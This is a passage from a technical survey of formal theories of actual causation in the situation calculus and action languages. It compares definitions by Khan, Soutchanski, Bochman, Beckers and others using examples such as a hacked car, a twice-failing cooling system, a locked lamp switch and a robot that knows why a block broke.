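The difference shows up when we delete the first teleHack. The recovery joins the set. Installing the patches joins it too, because in the full narrative without the recovery, the car is still hacked from time-stamp 0 and the patches can't be installed. But the driver could patch a car that nobody had attacked, and Khan and Soutchanski keep the patches in their own analysis of this case. The verdict here is the same either way, but it differs in the cooling system example below.

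Khan and Soutchanski also wanted a condition that is *sufficient* for the outcome, and dependence on a single action is not. The outcome depends on the drive to I2, but that drive does not get a car hacked unless H1 attacks it. So they apply the deletion test to a whole contributing chain by deleting its last action. Deleting the keyHack also removes the erasure of the patches and H2's second attack, so no car ends up hacked. The chain of the drive and the keyHack therefore passes. The chain consisting of H2's first attack fails, as we have seen.

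### Cutting the narrative before the primary cause

Preemption defeats this test as well. In a second narrative, nobody installs or erases any patches:

teleHack(H2, C), recover(C), drive(C, I1, I2), keyHack(H1, C), teleHack(H2, C)

The enduring producer again consists of the drive and the keyHack, now at time-stamps 2 and 3. But if we delete the keyHack, H2's last attack is still possible, because the car has been vulnerable all along. The car still ends up hacked, so the outcome does not depend on the keyHack, and it does not depend on the drive either.

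In the first narrative, the keyHack passed the but-for test only because of the patches. H2 could not have attacked again unless someone had erased them, and nobody could have erased them without first hacking the car. The rival attack therefore depended on the action that preempted it. Rival actions are often independent, as Billy's throw is of Suzy's, and in those cases the test fails.

Khan and Soutchanski deal with this by looking at an earlier point in the narrative. Let αₙ be the last action of a contributing chain and σₙ the situation in which it occurs. The chain is *weakly sufficient* for the outcome φ if

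¬φ(σₙ)

In effect, the 2020 analysis cuts the narrative just before αₙ and checks whether the outcome is false there. This also removes every later action, including any that would have brought about the outcome instead. In the second narrative, the cut leaves teleHack(H2, C), recover(C) and drive(C, I1, I2). The car is then at I2 and not hacked, so the drive and the keyHack together are weakly sufficient.

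They then prove that every enduring producer is weakly sufficient. On this basis, they describe enduring production as necessary and sufficient for being an actual cause.

The proof is very short because weak sufficiency adds nothing to the earlier definitions. An action can be a contributor only if the outcome was false just before it. Every contributing chain, including H2's first attack, is therefore weakly sufficient, whether or not its effect lasted. Khan and Soutchanski acknowledge that weak sufficiency alone does not make something a cause and that the outcome must also endure. They don't mention that the condition can never rule out a contributing chain.

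It is also doubtful that this is a but-for test. A but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened instead, whereas σₙ is an earlier stage of what actually happened, so the comparison here is between before and after. The two comparisons give the same answer if nothing else would have brought about the outcome later. In cases of preemption, something else would have, and those are the cases that weak sufficiency was meant to handle.

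Weak sufficiency treats the two narratives alike, even though without the keyHack the car would have escaped in the first but not in the second. This is awkward, because that kind of difference had a large effect on people's judgements in the experiments that Khan and Soutchanski cite. The verdict is still plausible, since H1 did take over the car in both narratives. But it is plausible because of the order of events, as it was in 2018, and not because of what would have happened otherwise.

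### The same chains as in 2018

Khan and Soutchanski's main theorem is that a set of actions is an enduring producer if and only if it is the achievement causal chain of the 2018 definition. Both definitions use the same formulas and require the actions to make them true and leave them true in the same way. An enduring producer must also be impossible to extend further back, which corresponds to continuing the 2018 search until it finds nothing more.

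The theorem is correct, but it relates two ways of writing the same definition, one working backwards and the other forwards, so it gives the 2018 definition no independent support. Liu and Belle describe the 2020 account as counterfactual but object to its "complex recursive definition". The counterfactual part changes none of the verdicts. For example, when the robot picks up C and then D, picking up C is still the only cause of its holding at least one object, even though it would have held D without picking up C.

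Khan and Soutchanski conclude that the 2018 definition "can be understood in counterfactual terms". This is fair if a comparison with an earlier stage of the narrative counts as counterfactual. It is too strong if the phrase means that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. (They also use the definition to illustrate John Mackie's account of causes as parts of sufficient conditions.)

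The theorem is useful in practice because it lets a program compute the new causes by the simpler 2018 method. Khan and Soutchanski wrote a preliminary version based on regression and tried it on queries about the car and about a simple blocks world with about 20 blocks. It found the causes in less than 0.02 seconds. The program could not handle outcomes with quantifiers, so a query would have had to name a car instead of using "some car is hacked". They don't give the lengths of the blocks-world narratives, so we can infer little from the figure about how the running time grows.

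### A cooling system that fails twice

The proposition about contribution is false. The counterexample comes from a later paper by Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, who use it for another purpose. The cooling system of a nuclear power plant fails, engineers repair it, and it fails again. The system can fail only if it is working, and the engineers can repair it only if it has failed. If we leave out some radiation measurements that affect nothing, the narrative is

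fail, repair, fail

with time-stamps 0 to 2. The outcome is that the system is broken.

The second failure is the primary cause. Regressing "the system is broken" through a failure gives a formula that is always true, so only the failure's precondition remains, which is that the system is working. The repair made this true again after the first failure, so the repair comes next in the chain. The repair's precondition is that the system is broken, which the first failure made true. The first failure's precondition already held at the start, so the search ends there. Khan and colleagues likewise count all three actions as causes.

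By the equivalence theorem, the three actions form the enduring producer. According to the proposition, no proper subsequence of them is both executable and produces the outcome. But the first failure alone is a counterexample, because it is possible in S₀ and the system is broken afterwards.

This is easy to miss because the proposition holds when we leave out exactly one action. The sequence *fail, fail* is impossible because a broken system cannot fail again. *Repair, fail* is impossible because there is nothing to repair, and *fail, repair* leaves the system working. The problem appears only when we leave out two actions, which the proposition also covers.

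The improved deletion test gives a different picture of the three causes. If we skip impossible actions in order, the results are as follows:

| Deleted action | What remains | System at the end | Does the outcome depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail at 0 | fail at 2 | broken | no |
| repair at 1 | fail at 0 | broken | no |
| fail at 2 | fail at 0, repair at 1 | working | yes |

For the first failure, the formal definition disagrees with this table. Deleting that failure makes the repair impossible, so the repair joins the set to be removed. The definition then removes only the repair from the full narrative. This leaves the system broken from time-stamp 0, so the second failure is impossible and also joins the set. With no actions left, the system works, so the definition makes the outcome depend on the first failure. This is very unlikely to be what Khan and Soutchanski intended. They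 describe the set in words as the later actions "whose preconditions are broken by the removal" of the deleted one, and deleting the first failure doesn't break the preconditions of the second, because a system that has never failed can still fail at time-stamp 2.

Under both versions of the test, the outcome does not depend on the repair, because the system would still be broken without it. Khan and colleagues defend the repair as a cause because the second failure could not have occurred without it. That is correct, but it shows only that the second failure depends on the repair, not that the system's final broken state does. It is also counterintuitive to count mending a system among the reasons it is broken.

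The achievement chain includes the repair because the chain explains how the outcome most recently came about, and the system could not break again without first being repaired. Someone who asks "why did it fail the second time?" may well want to know about the repair. The but-for test instead concerns whether the outcome holds at the end, however it arose. As with the hiker and the boulder, each link in the chain seems right, but together the links do not show that the first event caused the last.

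Cutting the narrative short does not help here. Khan and colleagues note that, in domains without continuous change, a preempted cause cannot come before the direct one. This is true of the primary cause, because the outcome is false just before it and only a later action could bring the outcome about. But if we delete an *indirect* cause, the preempted cause can come earlier. If we delete the repair, for example, the first failure keeps the system broken. The weak sufficiency test covers only the last action of a chain, so it never applies to a case like this.

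The proposition does hold for theories in which actions can make facts true but never false, and in which no precondition, context condition or outcome requires a fact to be false. In such theories, leaving out actions can never make more facts true. Now take a chain with some actions missing, and let αₖ be the last of the missing ones. Its formula φₖ was false just before αₖ in the full narrative, so it is still false with fewer actions before that point. If αₖ was the last action of the chain, φₖ is the outcome, so the outcome does not come about. Otherwise, the next action is either impossible or fails to make its own formula true, and the same goes for each action after it, so again the outcome does not come about.

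The theory of the two stones meets this restriction, because nobody can take back a throw or mend the bottle. The cooling system and the hacked car do not meet it. The car, for instance, drives away from intersections and recovers from attacks. The restriction therefore excludes Khan and Soutchanski's own example, although the proposition happens to hold there.

### A lamp with a locked switch

Khan and Soutchanski also state a theorem that links the deletion test to the 2018 definition: if an outcome counterfactually depends on an action, then that action is an achievement cause of the outcome. The converse is false because of preemption, but this direction seems right, because if deleting an action removes the outcome, the action presumably helped bring it about.

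A lamp is enough to refute it. Someone switches the lamp on, locks the switch and then presses "off". All three actions are always possible, but pressing "on" or "off" has an effect only if the switch is unlocked:

- Lit(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = on ∧ ¬Locked(s)) ∨ (Lit(s) ∧ (a ≠ off ∨ Locked(s)))
- Locked(do(a, s)) ↔ a = lock ∨ Locked(s)

At first the lamp is dark and the switch is unlocked. The narrative consists of the actions *on*, *lock* and *off*, in that order, and the outcome is that the lamp is lit.

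If we delete the locking, pressing "off" works and the lamp ends up dark, so the outcome depends on the locking. The two versions of the deletion test must give the same result here, because no deletion makes any action impossible.

The lamp became lit at time-stamp 0 and stayed lit, so switching it on is the primary cause. Regressing the outcome through that action gives "the switch is unlocked or the lamp is lit", which was true from the start, so the chain contains only the switching on. The locking is therefore not an achievement cause, and the theorem is false.

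The mistake is in the second half of the proof sketch, which leaves out outcomes that come about and are later lost. This half covers cases where the action that achieved the outcome is still there after the deletion. Khan and Soutchanski infer that this action no longer achieves the outcome in the shortened narrative, because the outcome is false at the end, and conclude that the deletion must have removed some condition the action needed. But in the shortened narrative, switching the lamp on does light it, and the lamp goes out only when someone later presses "off".

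An outcome can depend on an action that brought it about or on one that preserved it, and the achievement condition identifies only the first kind. The locking is a maintenance cause because it protected the lamp from a threat, the pressing of "off". Batusov and Soutchanski's 2019 example of the three signals refutes the theorem in the same way, as does the example of the robot that picks up C and D and then drops C.

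The theorem can easily be repaired by restricting it to narratives that contain no threats to the outcome or to any of the formulas behind it in the chain. Suppose that the axioms settle all the initial facts, and that we delete an action outside the chain and skip any others that become impossible. The first formula we need is true in S₀. No remaining action can make it false, so it is still true when the first action of the chain is due. That action is therefore possible and makes the next formula true, and so on up to the outcome. Since the outcome still comes about, it can depend only on actions in the chain. The lamp's narrative violates the restriction because pressing "off" is a threat.

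We can also keep every narrative and enlarge the set of causes by using Batusov and Soutchanski's full definition, which includes maintenance causes. The theorem then becomes true for the deletion test that goes through the actions in order and skips impossible ones, again if the initial facts are complete. We can check this one action at a time. If an action achieved the outcome or threatened it, the full definition already includes the causes of whatever made the action succeed or fail. An action that did neither cannot destroy the outcome, with or without the deleted action. So every action the outcome depends on is an actual cause under the full definition. The converse remains false, because the full definition still counts the repair of the cooling system as a cause of its being broken.

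## Definitions based on sufficiency, 2018 to 2022

To apply a but-for test, we have to decide what would have happened without the supposed cause. An older tradition avoids this question by treating a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough for the outcome. General laws determine whether a set is enough, so we don't have to imagine the cause absent. The idea descends from the first of Hume's two definitions of cause, which is based on regularities. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, notes that Pearl originally intended to capture this idea with structural models, but that later variants, including Halpern and Pearl's, left it out.

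### INUS conditions and the NESS test

The philosopher John Mackie described a cause as an *INUS condition*, an Insufficient but Nonredundant part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. In the robot's room, dropping D while it is fragile is sufficient to break it, but would be unnecessary if the room also had a bomb that could break D. The drop alone is insufficient because a sturdy D would survive it, but it is nonredundant because D would not break just from being fragile. The drop and D's fragility are therefore both INUS conditions of the breakage.

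In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the *NESS test* for tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions that actually held beforehand. Wright was responding to cases where the but-for test fails, such as the forest fire where either the match or the lightning was enough. The match is needed in the set "match, dry forest" and the lightning in the set "lightning, dry forest". Both sets were sufficient and all their members were present, so both events are causes.

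Mackie's version fails under preemption. When Suzy and Billy both throw, Billy's throw, his good aim and a bottle within range together guarantee that the bottle will end up shattered. The other two conditions do not guarantee this without his throw. Billy's throw is therefore an INUS condition of the shattering, although his stone never touched the bottle.

Wright later answered that the set must be *causally* sufficient, meaning that every condition in the relevant causal law must be met. This correctly rules out Billy's throw as a cause, because his stone would have had to hit an intact bottle and didn't. But a formal definition has to specify which laws and intermediate steps matter.

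### Bochman's active rules

Bochman (2018), in *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting*, uses the causal calculus, a logic of rules such as A ⇒ B, read as "A causes B". Each structural equation becomes a set of rules, some for when its variable is true and others for when it is false. A rule is *active* if all its conditions actually held. A fact c is then an actual cause of a fact e if there is a set L of actual facts such that:

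1. c and L together yield e through the active rules.
2. L alone does not.

The usual equations for the two stones give eight rules, of which three are active:

- ST ⇒ SH
- SH ⇒ BS
- SH ⇒ ¬BH

Suzy's throw yields the shattering through the first two rules. Billy's throw appears in no active rule, so it is not a cause. Bochman reaches this verdict without supposing, as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition requires, that Billy's accurate stone fails to hit an intact bottle.

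Omissions can be causes under this definition, because a rule can have a negative condition. Suppose the assassin does not poison the coffee, so the backup does. The active rules lead from "the assassin does not act" to "the backup acts" and then to the death, so the assassin's omission is a cause of the death. Bochman accepts this result. But the hiker story has the same equations, with "there is no boulder" in place of the assassin's act and the dodge in place of the backup's, so the definition also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival.

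Under Bochman's definition, an event can pass the but-for test and still not be a cause. In one of his examples, A flips a switch, which forces B to flip another, and C gets a shock if the two switches are in the same position. The active rules are A ⇒ B and A, B ⇒ C. A's flip alone is sufficient for the shock, so B's flip is never a needed element of a sufficient set, even though C would not have been shocked without it. Bochman considers this verdict more discriminating than the counterfactual one. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, treats the failure to include every but-for cause as proof that Bochman has not captured the NESS test. Unlike Bochman's definition, the achievement condition makes B's flip the primary cause of the switches being in the same position, because they match at first, differ after A's flip and match again after B's.

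Bochman's causal calculus has no explicit time, so the modeller must encode the order of events in the rules. His shorter version of the bottle story has the rules ST ⇒ BS and BT, ¬ST ⇒ BS. The second rule includes the condition ¬ST only because Suzy's stone arrives first.

Bochman applies the same method to a story in which an assassin decides not to poison the coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The rules are ¬A ⇒ ¬D and A, B ⇒ ¬D, where A is the poisoning, B the antidote and D the death. Only the first rule is active, so the assassin's restraint is the cause of survival. The rules B ⇒ ¬D and ¬A, ¬B ⇒ ¬D predict survival in exactly the same cases, but with them only the antidote would be a cause. Bochman acknowledges that the answer depends on how the rules are written and suggests that this may be a feature of actual causation itself.

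### Production with a timing

In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens keep the order of events separate from the equations. They add a *timing*, which assigns a moment to every fact. An omission gets the earliest moment when the facts so far guarantee it.

A fact C *produces* a fact E if a chain leads from C to E in which each fact is a needed element of an actual set sufficient for the next, and nothing in that set comes later than the fact it helps to produce. C is an actual cause of E if two things hold:

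- C produced E.
- If C had been false, its being false would not have produced E.

The second clause considers what would have happened without C, so this definition combines the two traditions. It counts every event that passes the but-for test as a cause. Beckers and Vennekens prove that E depends on C exactly when C produces E and the absence of C would produce the absence of E. The definition's second clause is weaker, since it requires only that the absence of C would not produce E.

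Their model of the two stones treats the children alike. SA and BA stand for the arrival of Suzy's and Billy's stones at the bottle's location:

- SA = ST
- BA = BT
- BS = SA ∨ BA

Under this timing, Billy's stone arrives after the shattering, so his throw did not produce it. To model a case where his stone arrives first, we would change the timing and keep the equations, much as Khan and Soutchanski change the narrative and keep their axioms.

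Lee and Bareinboim report that, under this definition, Suzy's throw is not a cause, but they test a version without the timing, on Halpern and Pearl's equations, where Billy's stone hits only if Suzy's does not. There, Suzy's not throwing would itself help to produce the shattering, so her throw fails the second clause. Beckers and Vennekens reject those equations for this reason. In their own model, her not throwing would not help, and her throw is a cause.

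The second clause also implies, in line with intuition, that flipping the railway switch is not a cause of the train's arrival, because not flipping it would produce the arrival too. For the same reason, the boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival. But the clause also implies that the assassin's act is not a cause of the death if the backup is certain to succeed. Beckers and Vennekens reply that a backup might fail, and that the first agent's act is a cause if the model allows for this. Their reply may explain why Batusov and Soutchanski credit them with both opinions about the assassin. It also fits the different intuitions about the railway, since people trust a track more than a human backup.

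However, the order of the actions can matter too much. In the antidote story, the assassin decides against the poisoning before the bodyguard adds the antidote, and this restraint counts as the cause of survival. If the bodyguard acts first, the antidote counts as the cause instead, even though nobody adds any poison.

To deal with preemption, Beckers later proposed a weaker second clause, under which the absence of the cause must not produce the outcome *along the same path*. This clause makes the assassin a cause even if the backup is infallible. It also makes the railway switch a cause, because the alternative route runs along the other track. Beckers proposed a definition for nondeterministic models in 2025 and reports that it gives almost identical results. The third requirement in Lee and Bareinboim's 2026 definition is another clause of this kind.

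### Tracing each fact to an event

Action languages are simple notations for stating when events can occur and what they change. Like the situation calculus, they separate events from lasting facts. In *Explaining Actual Causation via Reasoning About Actions and Change*, LeBlanc (2018) uses an action language to define a *transition event* as an event where the outcome was false just before it and true just after it. The outcome need not stay true, so H2's first attack on the car and H1's later keyHack are both transition events.

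LeBlanc also labels earlier events by what they contributed. Suppose the robot picks up D, picks up C, quenches D and drops it, and the outcome is that D is broken and the robot holds C. The drop is the transition event. Picking up C *supports the outcome* because it made the robot hold C. Picking up D and quenching it *support the transition* because they established the conditions under which the drop broke D. The achievement causal chain contains the same four actions without these labels. LeBlanc labels only events, not omissions, and lists facts that were true from the start separately.

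Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, formalise the NESS test more directly. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find a smallest set of individual facts that were true at the time in question and together guarantee the outcome. There may be several such sets.
2. For each fact in each set, find the event that last made it true. These events are the direct causes.
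3. If a direct cause is a natural event, which occurs automatically when its triggering conditions hold, find the causes of those conditions in the same way. Stop on reaching an agent's action.

The achievement condition follows the truth of the outcome as a whole, whereas this definition follows each fact separately. The difference shows in three narratives that caused trouble for the but-for test or the achievement condition:

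| Narrative | Outcome | Achievement causes | Causes under Sarmiento and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup(C), pickup(D) | the robot holds C or D | pickup(C) | pickup(C), pickup(D) |
| pickup(C), pickup(D), drop(C) | the robot holds C or D | pickup(C) | pickup(D) |
| move(B1, B2), move(B1, B3) | B1 is on some block | move(B1, B2) | move(B1, B3) |

The definitions in the last two rows avoid the odd results of the 2018 definition because the causes now explain the facts that hold at the end. However, the language is less expressive because it has no quantifiers. "B1 is on some block" has to be written as a finite list of alternatives, which is impossible if there are infinitely many blocks.

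Sarmiento and colleagues criticise the achievement condition with a circuit of three parallel switches. Switch 1 starts closed, and one person opens it as another closes switch 2. Then someone closes switch 3 as someone else turns on the power, and a person connected to the circuit gets a shock. Under their definition, the causes are turning on the power and closing switches 2 and 3. They say that Batusov and Soutchanski would cite the initial closing of switch 1, which was open when the shock came. This is not quite right, since the 2018 definition allows only recorded actions as causes. But the complaint has a basis, because if the actions happen in sequence and switch 2 is closed before switch 1 is opened, "some switch is closed" is true from the start, and the achievement chain includes no switch. Closing switch 2 then counts only as a maintenance cause.

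Time consists of numbered steps, and several events can occur at one step. In the main example, waste from either of two factories is enough to close a village's water plant. If both factories start production at the same step, both are causes, whereas in the basic situation calculus one would have to start before the other. If one factory starts hours earlier, only that one is a cause, because the later waste changes nothing that leads to the closure.

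Omissions are not causes in this definition, although an event that made some fact false can be. The definition also excludes some events that pass the but-for test. One is locking the lamp's switch before someone presses "off". The lamp would have gone out without the lock, but the last event that made it lit was switching it on. Sarmiento and colleagues leave such prevention to future work. Another excluded event is picking up D before dropping it. The drop is an agent's action, so the search stops there, before reaching the pickup that made the drop possible.

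Sarmiento and colleagues implement the definition in answer set programming, in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions that satisfy a list of rules. One part of the program works out the events and facts at each step, and the other derives the causes. If an event caused a fact and the fact persists, a rule carries the cause forward to the next step. The program applies this rule only to single facts, because applying it to whole outcomes could make switch 1 count as a cause again. They prove that the program finds exactly the causes their definition allows, provided the outcome is a list of alternatives, none of them redundant.

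### Are achievement causes INUS conditions?

Khan and Soutchanski argue that their 2020 definition is linked to Mackie's. In their account, an enduring producer, the same thing as an achievement causal chain, is *sufficient* because its presence in the narrative guarantees the outcome, and *unnecessary* because a later action could have brought about the outcome instead. The action in it is *necessary* because the outcome was false just before it, and *insufficient* because the same action might achieve nothing in another situation. The order of actions in the narrative determines which INUS condition is the right one, so a preempted action such as H2's last attack does not count.

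Their formal results support two parts of this claim, that the chain is sufficient and that the order of the narrative selects only one chain. The rest is only illustrated. Their argument covers causes that consist of a single action, and they say the argument for longer chains is similar.

For longer chains, the difficult part is showing that every action is needed. The cooling system is a counterexample to their proposition that no smaller selection of the chain's actions achieves the outcome, because the first failure alone is enough, so the proposition cannot be used to show this. The "insufficient" condition can also fail, because picking up C always results in the robot holding C, but this matters less because Wright's test does not require a cause to be insufficient by itself.

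The claim holds for the theory of the two stones. Suzy's throw and her stone's hit are together enough to break the bottle, and neither is enough alone, because a stone can't hit until someone has thrown it.

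## What an agent knows about causes and why it acted, 2019 to 2023

An agent whose plan has failed may need to find out why, often without knowing all the facts, before it can make a better one. Batusov and Soutchanski's 2018 definition cannot represent this reasoning because it is stated outside the logic. Under that definition, an action is a cause if the axioms entail certain formulas, which we get by rewriting others. No formula of the situation calculus means "this action caused that outcome", so we can't write "the robot knows that this action caused that outcome" either. Khan and Lespérance (2021) supplied such a formula in *Knowing Why* and used it to define what an agent knows about causes.

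### A formula for causes

The 2018 search uses regression to step back from each cause to the conditions behind it. Khan and Lespérance instead let an outcome mention later actions. An outcome φ may contain fluents, Poss(a) ("action a is possible") and After(a, φ) ("φ would hold after a"), combined using "and", "not" and "some". φ does not name a situation, and φ[s] means that φ is true in situation s. For example, After(drop(D), Broken(D)) is true in s if D is broken in do(drop(D), s). Regression would turn this formula into "D is fragile or broken", which is true in the same situations, but the definition no longer requires any rewriting.

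Khan and Lespérance also identify each action by its time-stamp, which is the same as that of the situation s in which it occurs, written start(s). When an agent is unsure of the facts, "the drop at time-stamp 4" can therefore refer to the corresponding action in every history the agent considers possible, even though the situations in those histories differ.

The formula for a primary cause, with s as the end of the narrative, is

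CausesDirectly(a, t, φ, s) ↔ ∃s′ (start(s′) = t ∧ do(a, s′) ⊑ s ∧ executable(s) ∧ ¬φ[s′] ∧ ∀s″ (do(a, s′) ⊑ s″ ⊑ s → φ[s″]))

Its parts mean the following:

- ∃s′ and start(s′) = t: there is a situation s′ with time-stamp t.
- do(a, s′) ⊑ s: the narrative continues from s′ with action a.
- executable(s): every action in the narrative was possible when it occurred.
- ¬φ[s′]: the outcome was false just before a.
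- ∀s″ (…): the outcome was true just after a and at every later stage of the narrative.

This is the achievement condition again, but as a formula that can be true in one possible history and false in another. (The printed version also requires the action to come after S₀. Taken literally, this would leave histories that begin in any other initial situation without causes, so S₀ must stand for whichever initial situation the history begins in.)

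The formula for all causes, direct and indirect, is

Causes(a, t, φ, s) ↔ ∀P (rule 1 ∧ rule 2 → P(a, t, φ, s))

The two rules apply to every a, t, φ and s:

1. CausesDirectly(a, t, φ, s) → P(a, t, φ, s)
2. ∃a′, t′, s′ (CausesDirectly(a′, t′, φ, s) ∧ start(s′) = t′ ∧ s′ ⊏ s ∧ P(a, t, Poss(a′) ∧ After(a′, φ), s′)) → P(a, t, φ, s)

P stands for any relation between an action, a time-stamp, an outcome and a narrative. Rule 1 puts every primary cause into P. Rule 2 goes one step back from the primary cause of φ, an action a′ with time-stamp t′, to s′, the part of the narrative s before a′ (s′ ⊏ s means that s′ is an earlier stage of s). The new outcome is "a′ is possible, and φ would hold after it". If P holds between an action and this new outcome in s′, it must also hold between that action and φ in s.

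The "for every P" at the front is needed because many relations satisfy both rules, including one that makes everything a cause of everything. With it, an action counts as a cause only if every relation that satisfies the rules includes it. This defines the smallest such relation, which contains only what the rules require.

The formula quantifies over relations, so it is second-order. But Khan and Lespérance prove that when the narrative, the action and the time-stamp are all specified, it is equivalent to a formula that regression can handle. The causal chain can't have more steps than the narrative has actions, so we can write the steps out.

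The new version also finds pickup(D), the cause that the 2018 chain misses when the axioms don't settle whether D was fragile at first. The new formula is true of pickup(D) whether or not D was fragile at first, so the axioms entail that it is a cause.

### Which drop broke the block?

To represent what an agent doesn't know, the calculus needs several initial situations, one for each way things might have been at the start. K(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent thinks it could be in s′. Knowledge is truth in all the situations that the agent considers possible:

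Know(φ, s) ↔ ∀s′ (K(s′, s) → φ[s′])

The actual situation is always among those the agent considers possible, so whatever the agent knows is true. The agent also knows what it knows and what it doesn't. It knows that an action caused an outcome if Causes is true of that action in every situation it considers possible.

Khan and Lespérance's example is a variant of the robot's room with two blocks, B1 and B2. The robot has one gripper, so it can pick up a block only when its hand is empty. It can quench a block without holding it. At first it holds B1, and both blocks are whole and sturdy. The robot knows that they are whole but not whether they are fragile. The narrative is

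drop(B1), quench(B1), quench(B2), pickup(B1), drop(B1)

and the outcome is that B1 is broken.

The robot starts with four possibilities, since each block may or may not be fragile, but only B1's fragility affects the result. If B1 was sturdy, as it actually was, it survived the first drop and broke at the second. For the second drop to break B1, the robot had to be holding it, which the pickup achieved. For the pickup to lead to a breakage, the robot's hand had to be empty and B1 had to be fragile. The first drop emptied the hand, and quenching then made B1 fragile. If B1 was fragile from the start, it broke at the first drop and the other actions changed nothing.

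| Action | Time-stamp | If B1 was sturdy at first | If B1 was fragile at first | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drop(B1) | 0 | cause | primary cause | it is a cause |
| quench(B1) | 1 | cause | not a cause | neither |
| quench(B2) | 2 | not a cause | not a cause | it is not a cause |
| pickup(B1) | 3 | cause | not a cause | neither |
| drop(B1) | 4 | primary cause | not a cause | neither |

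The robot knows that B1 is broken but not which drop broke it. It knows that the first drop is a cause of some kind, and that quenching B2 is not a cause.

The first drop, the only cause the robot is sure of, fails the but-for test. If we delete it, the robot is still holding B1 when it quenches it. The robot can't pick up a block it already holds, so we skip the pickup, and the last drop breaks B1 anyway, whether B1 was sturdy or fragile at first. In the actual history, the other three causes pass the test, and the first drop is a cause only because it emptied the robot's hand and so made the pickup possible. But the robot needed the pickup only because it had dropped the block. If B1 was fragile at first, no action passes the test, because either drop would have broken it without the other. A robot that used the but-for test would therefore not know of any cause.

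Khan and Soutchanski had already shown in 2019 that the same actions can have different causes in different possible histories. In their example of the hacked car, the car knows that it is damaged, but not whether its collision-avoidance system was corrupted at the start. If it was, the first turn did the damage and the hack made no difference. Their definition compares whole causal chains. An agent knows the chain if the chains in all the histories it considers possible contain the same actions at corresponding points. The car doesn't meet this condition, so the only result under the 2019 definition is that it doesn't know the chain. Under the 2021 definition, the car does know that the drive from I to J is a cause, because it is in both chains.

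The 2019 definition is also stated outside the logic, so we can't use it within a larger formula such as "the hacker knows that the car doesn't know what damaged it". And it is unclear what the definition implies if the car thinks it may have been damaged from the start, since that history has no causal chain to compare. Under the 2021 definition, the car then knows of no cause, because no action caused the damage in that history.

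### Finding out by looking or being told

Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque devised a successor-state axiom for K that specifies how an agent's knowledge changes. When an action occurs, the agent discards the situations it considered possible in which the action was impossible, and extends the rest by that action. If the action was a *sensing action*, the agent also discards the situations in which the sensor would have given a different reading.

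Being told something can work in the same way. In the later work on explanation, one agent can *inform* another of a fact only if the speaker knows it. A listener who learns that this action has occurred can therefore rule out every situation in which the speaker didn't know the fact. The fact is true in all the situations that remain.

Suppose the robot knows that a block is fragile at first if and only if it is made of glass, and after the second drop it senses whether B1 is glass. B1 is not glass, so the robot discards the histories in which B1 was fragile at first. Only the sturdy column of the table remains, so the robot now knows all four causes and that quenching B2 is not one. Sensing whether B1 is fragile *now* would not have ruled out any histories, because the quenching made it fragile in all of them.

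Khan and Lespérance generalise this in a theorem. After sensing whether some condition holds, an agent knows, for every action in the narrative, whether that action caused the outcome, provided that the causes are the same in all the possible histories that agree with the reading. This nearly restates what it means to know the causes, but it shows that a sensor is useful when it separates histories with different causes, as the glass sensor does. The theorem extends to sensors that return a number and to being told something.

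A second theorem shows that an agent that knows whether an action caused an outcome keeps knowing this as long as it continuously knows that the outcome holds. If the outcome stops holding and then comes about again, as when someone repairs a broken block and drops it again, some of the causes will be different, and the agent may not know the new ones.

### Every agent sees every action

Under the axiom for K, every agent learns of every action as it occurs. Agents may be ignorant of the initial facts, and therefore of an action's effects, but they always know the narrative. This excludes a common kind of ignorance about causes, not knowing what was done or who did it. For example, a court may not know whether a defendant set a fire or it started by accident, and a robot that returns to a room and finds a block broken doesn't know what happened to it.

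Some of these cases can be represented by moving the uncertainty into the initial facts. Khan and Soutchanski mention secret ballots, where a voter may have cast the decisive vote without the others' knowing. Suppose that three people vote in turn on a motion that passes with two votes, and that each ballot counts for or against according to a preference that only the voter knows. An observer sees all three ballots go into the box and then learns that the motion passed. The causes are the first two votes in favour:

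| Voters against | Causes |
|---|---|
| none | first and second ballots |
| the third | first and second ballots |
| the second | first and third ballots |
| the first | second and third ballots |

Each ballot is a cause in at least one row but not all. The observer knows the outcome but can't tell whether any particular ballot caused it.

This method doesn't work for the broken block, because there the agent is unsure which actions occurred. Khan and Soutchanski suggest replacing knowledge with belief, which may be false. An agent could then believe that different actions occurred in different possible histories, and could wrongly think its own action was a cause. Neither paper develops this, since agents would need a way to give up false beliefs. In *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv relax a different assumption, that each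 action has only one possible result.

### A stolen PIN

Outcomes may also contain Know, so we can ask what caused an agent to know something. In Khan and Lespérance's example, a thief goes to the bank, waits in the queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the customer's bank card, drinks a free coffee and withdraws $500. These seven actions are time-stamped 0 to 6.

The first outcome is that the thief knows the PIN, meaning that the PIN is the same number in every situation the thief considers possible. Peeking is the primary cause. Going to the bank is also a cause, because the thief could peek only when in the same bank as the customer.

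The second outcome is that the thief has $500. Its causes are going to the bank, peeking, stealing the card and withdrawing the money. Peeking is a sensing action that changes only what the thief knows, yet it is a cause of a physical outcome because the precondition for the withdrawal is that the thief has the card and knows its PIN. If the axioms required only the card, peeking would not be a cause.

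All four actions pass the but-for test, since if any one of them is removed, the withdrawal is either missing or impossible. The example also shows how strong the assumption about observation is. The customer sees the thief peek, but learns nothing about the PIN from it.

### Why the drone took the detour

People often explain what someone did by citing what the person wanted. Khan argued in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) that the 2021 account can't support such explanations because it doesn't model motives. Khan and Maryam Rostamigiv added motives in *On Explaining Agent Behaviour via Root Cause Analysis* (2023). *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States (Extended Abstract)* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) presents the same account informally, using an example with drones.

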